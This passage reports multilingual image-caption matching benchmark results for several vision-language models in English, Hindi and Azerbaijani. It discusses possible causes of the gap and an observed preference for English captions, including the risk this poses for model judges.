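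A model has to choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. An example counts as correct only if all four choices are right, and generative models must also make the same choices when the options are in reverse order.

| Model | English | Hindi | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3% | 69.5% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Aya Vision 8B | 49.6% | 30.1% | 12.5% |
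| MEXMA-SigLIP2 | 67.8% | 68.4% | 65.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 22 points lower in Azerbaijani, which has the least web text of the 14 languages, than in English. The strict scoring exaggerates this gap, because a single mistake in an example's eight comparisons fails the whole example. If the mistakes were independent, the scores would correspond to about 96% accuracy per comparison in English and 92% in Azerbaijani, which is still about twice as many errors in Azerbaijani.

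Poor translation is unlikely to be the cause, because MEXMA-SigLIP2, which encodes text and images separately and compares the results, scores almost as well in Azerbaijani as in English on the same captions. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) reports that models of this general type also agree well with human ratings of captions in several languages. They could help check short descriptions in languages where generative judges are weak, but they don't explain their scores or follow a line of reasoning.

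The problem may lie more in how the model understands the text than in which parts of the image it attends to. According to *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B distributes its attention over an image in much the same way whichever of ten languages the question is in, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 (identical patterns would score 1). But the study doesn't compare these patterns with those for unrelated questions about the same image, which might also be similar.

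Manea and colleagues also paired a correct non-English caption with a wrong English one. Most models tended to choose the English caption, even when they could match the image correctly within a single language. Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English and Qwen3-VL the weakest. The instructions were in English, which may have added to the effect. A judge with this preference could reward a chatbot more for a wrong image description in English than for a correct one in the user's language.
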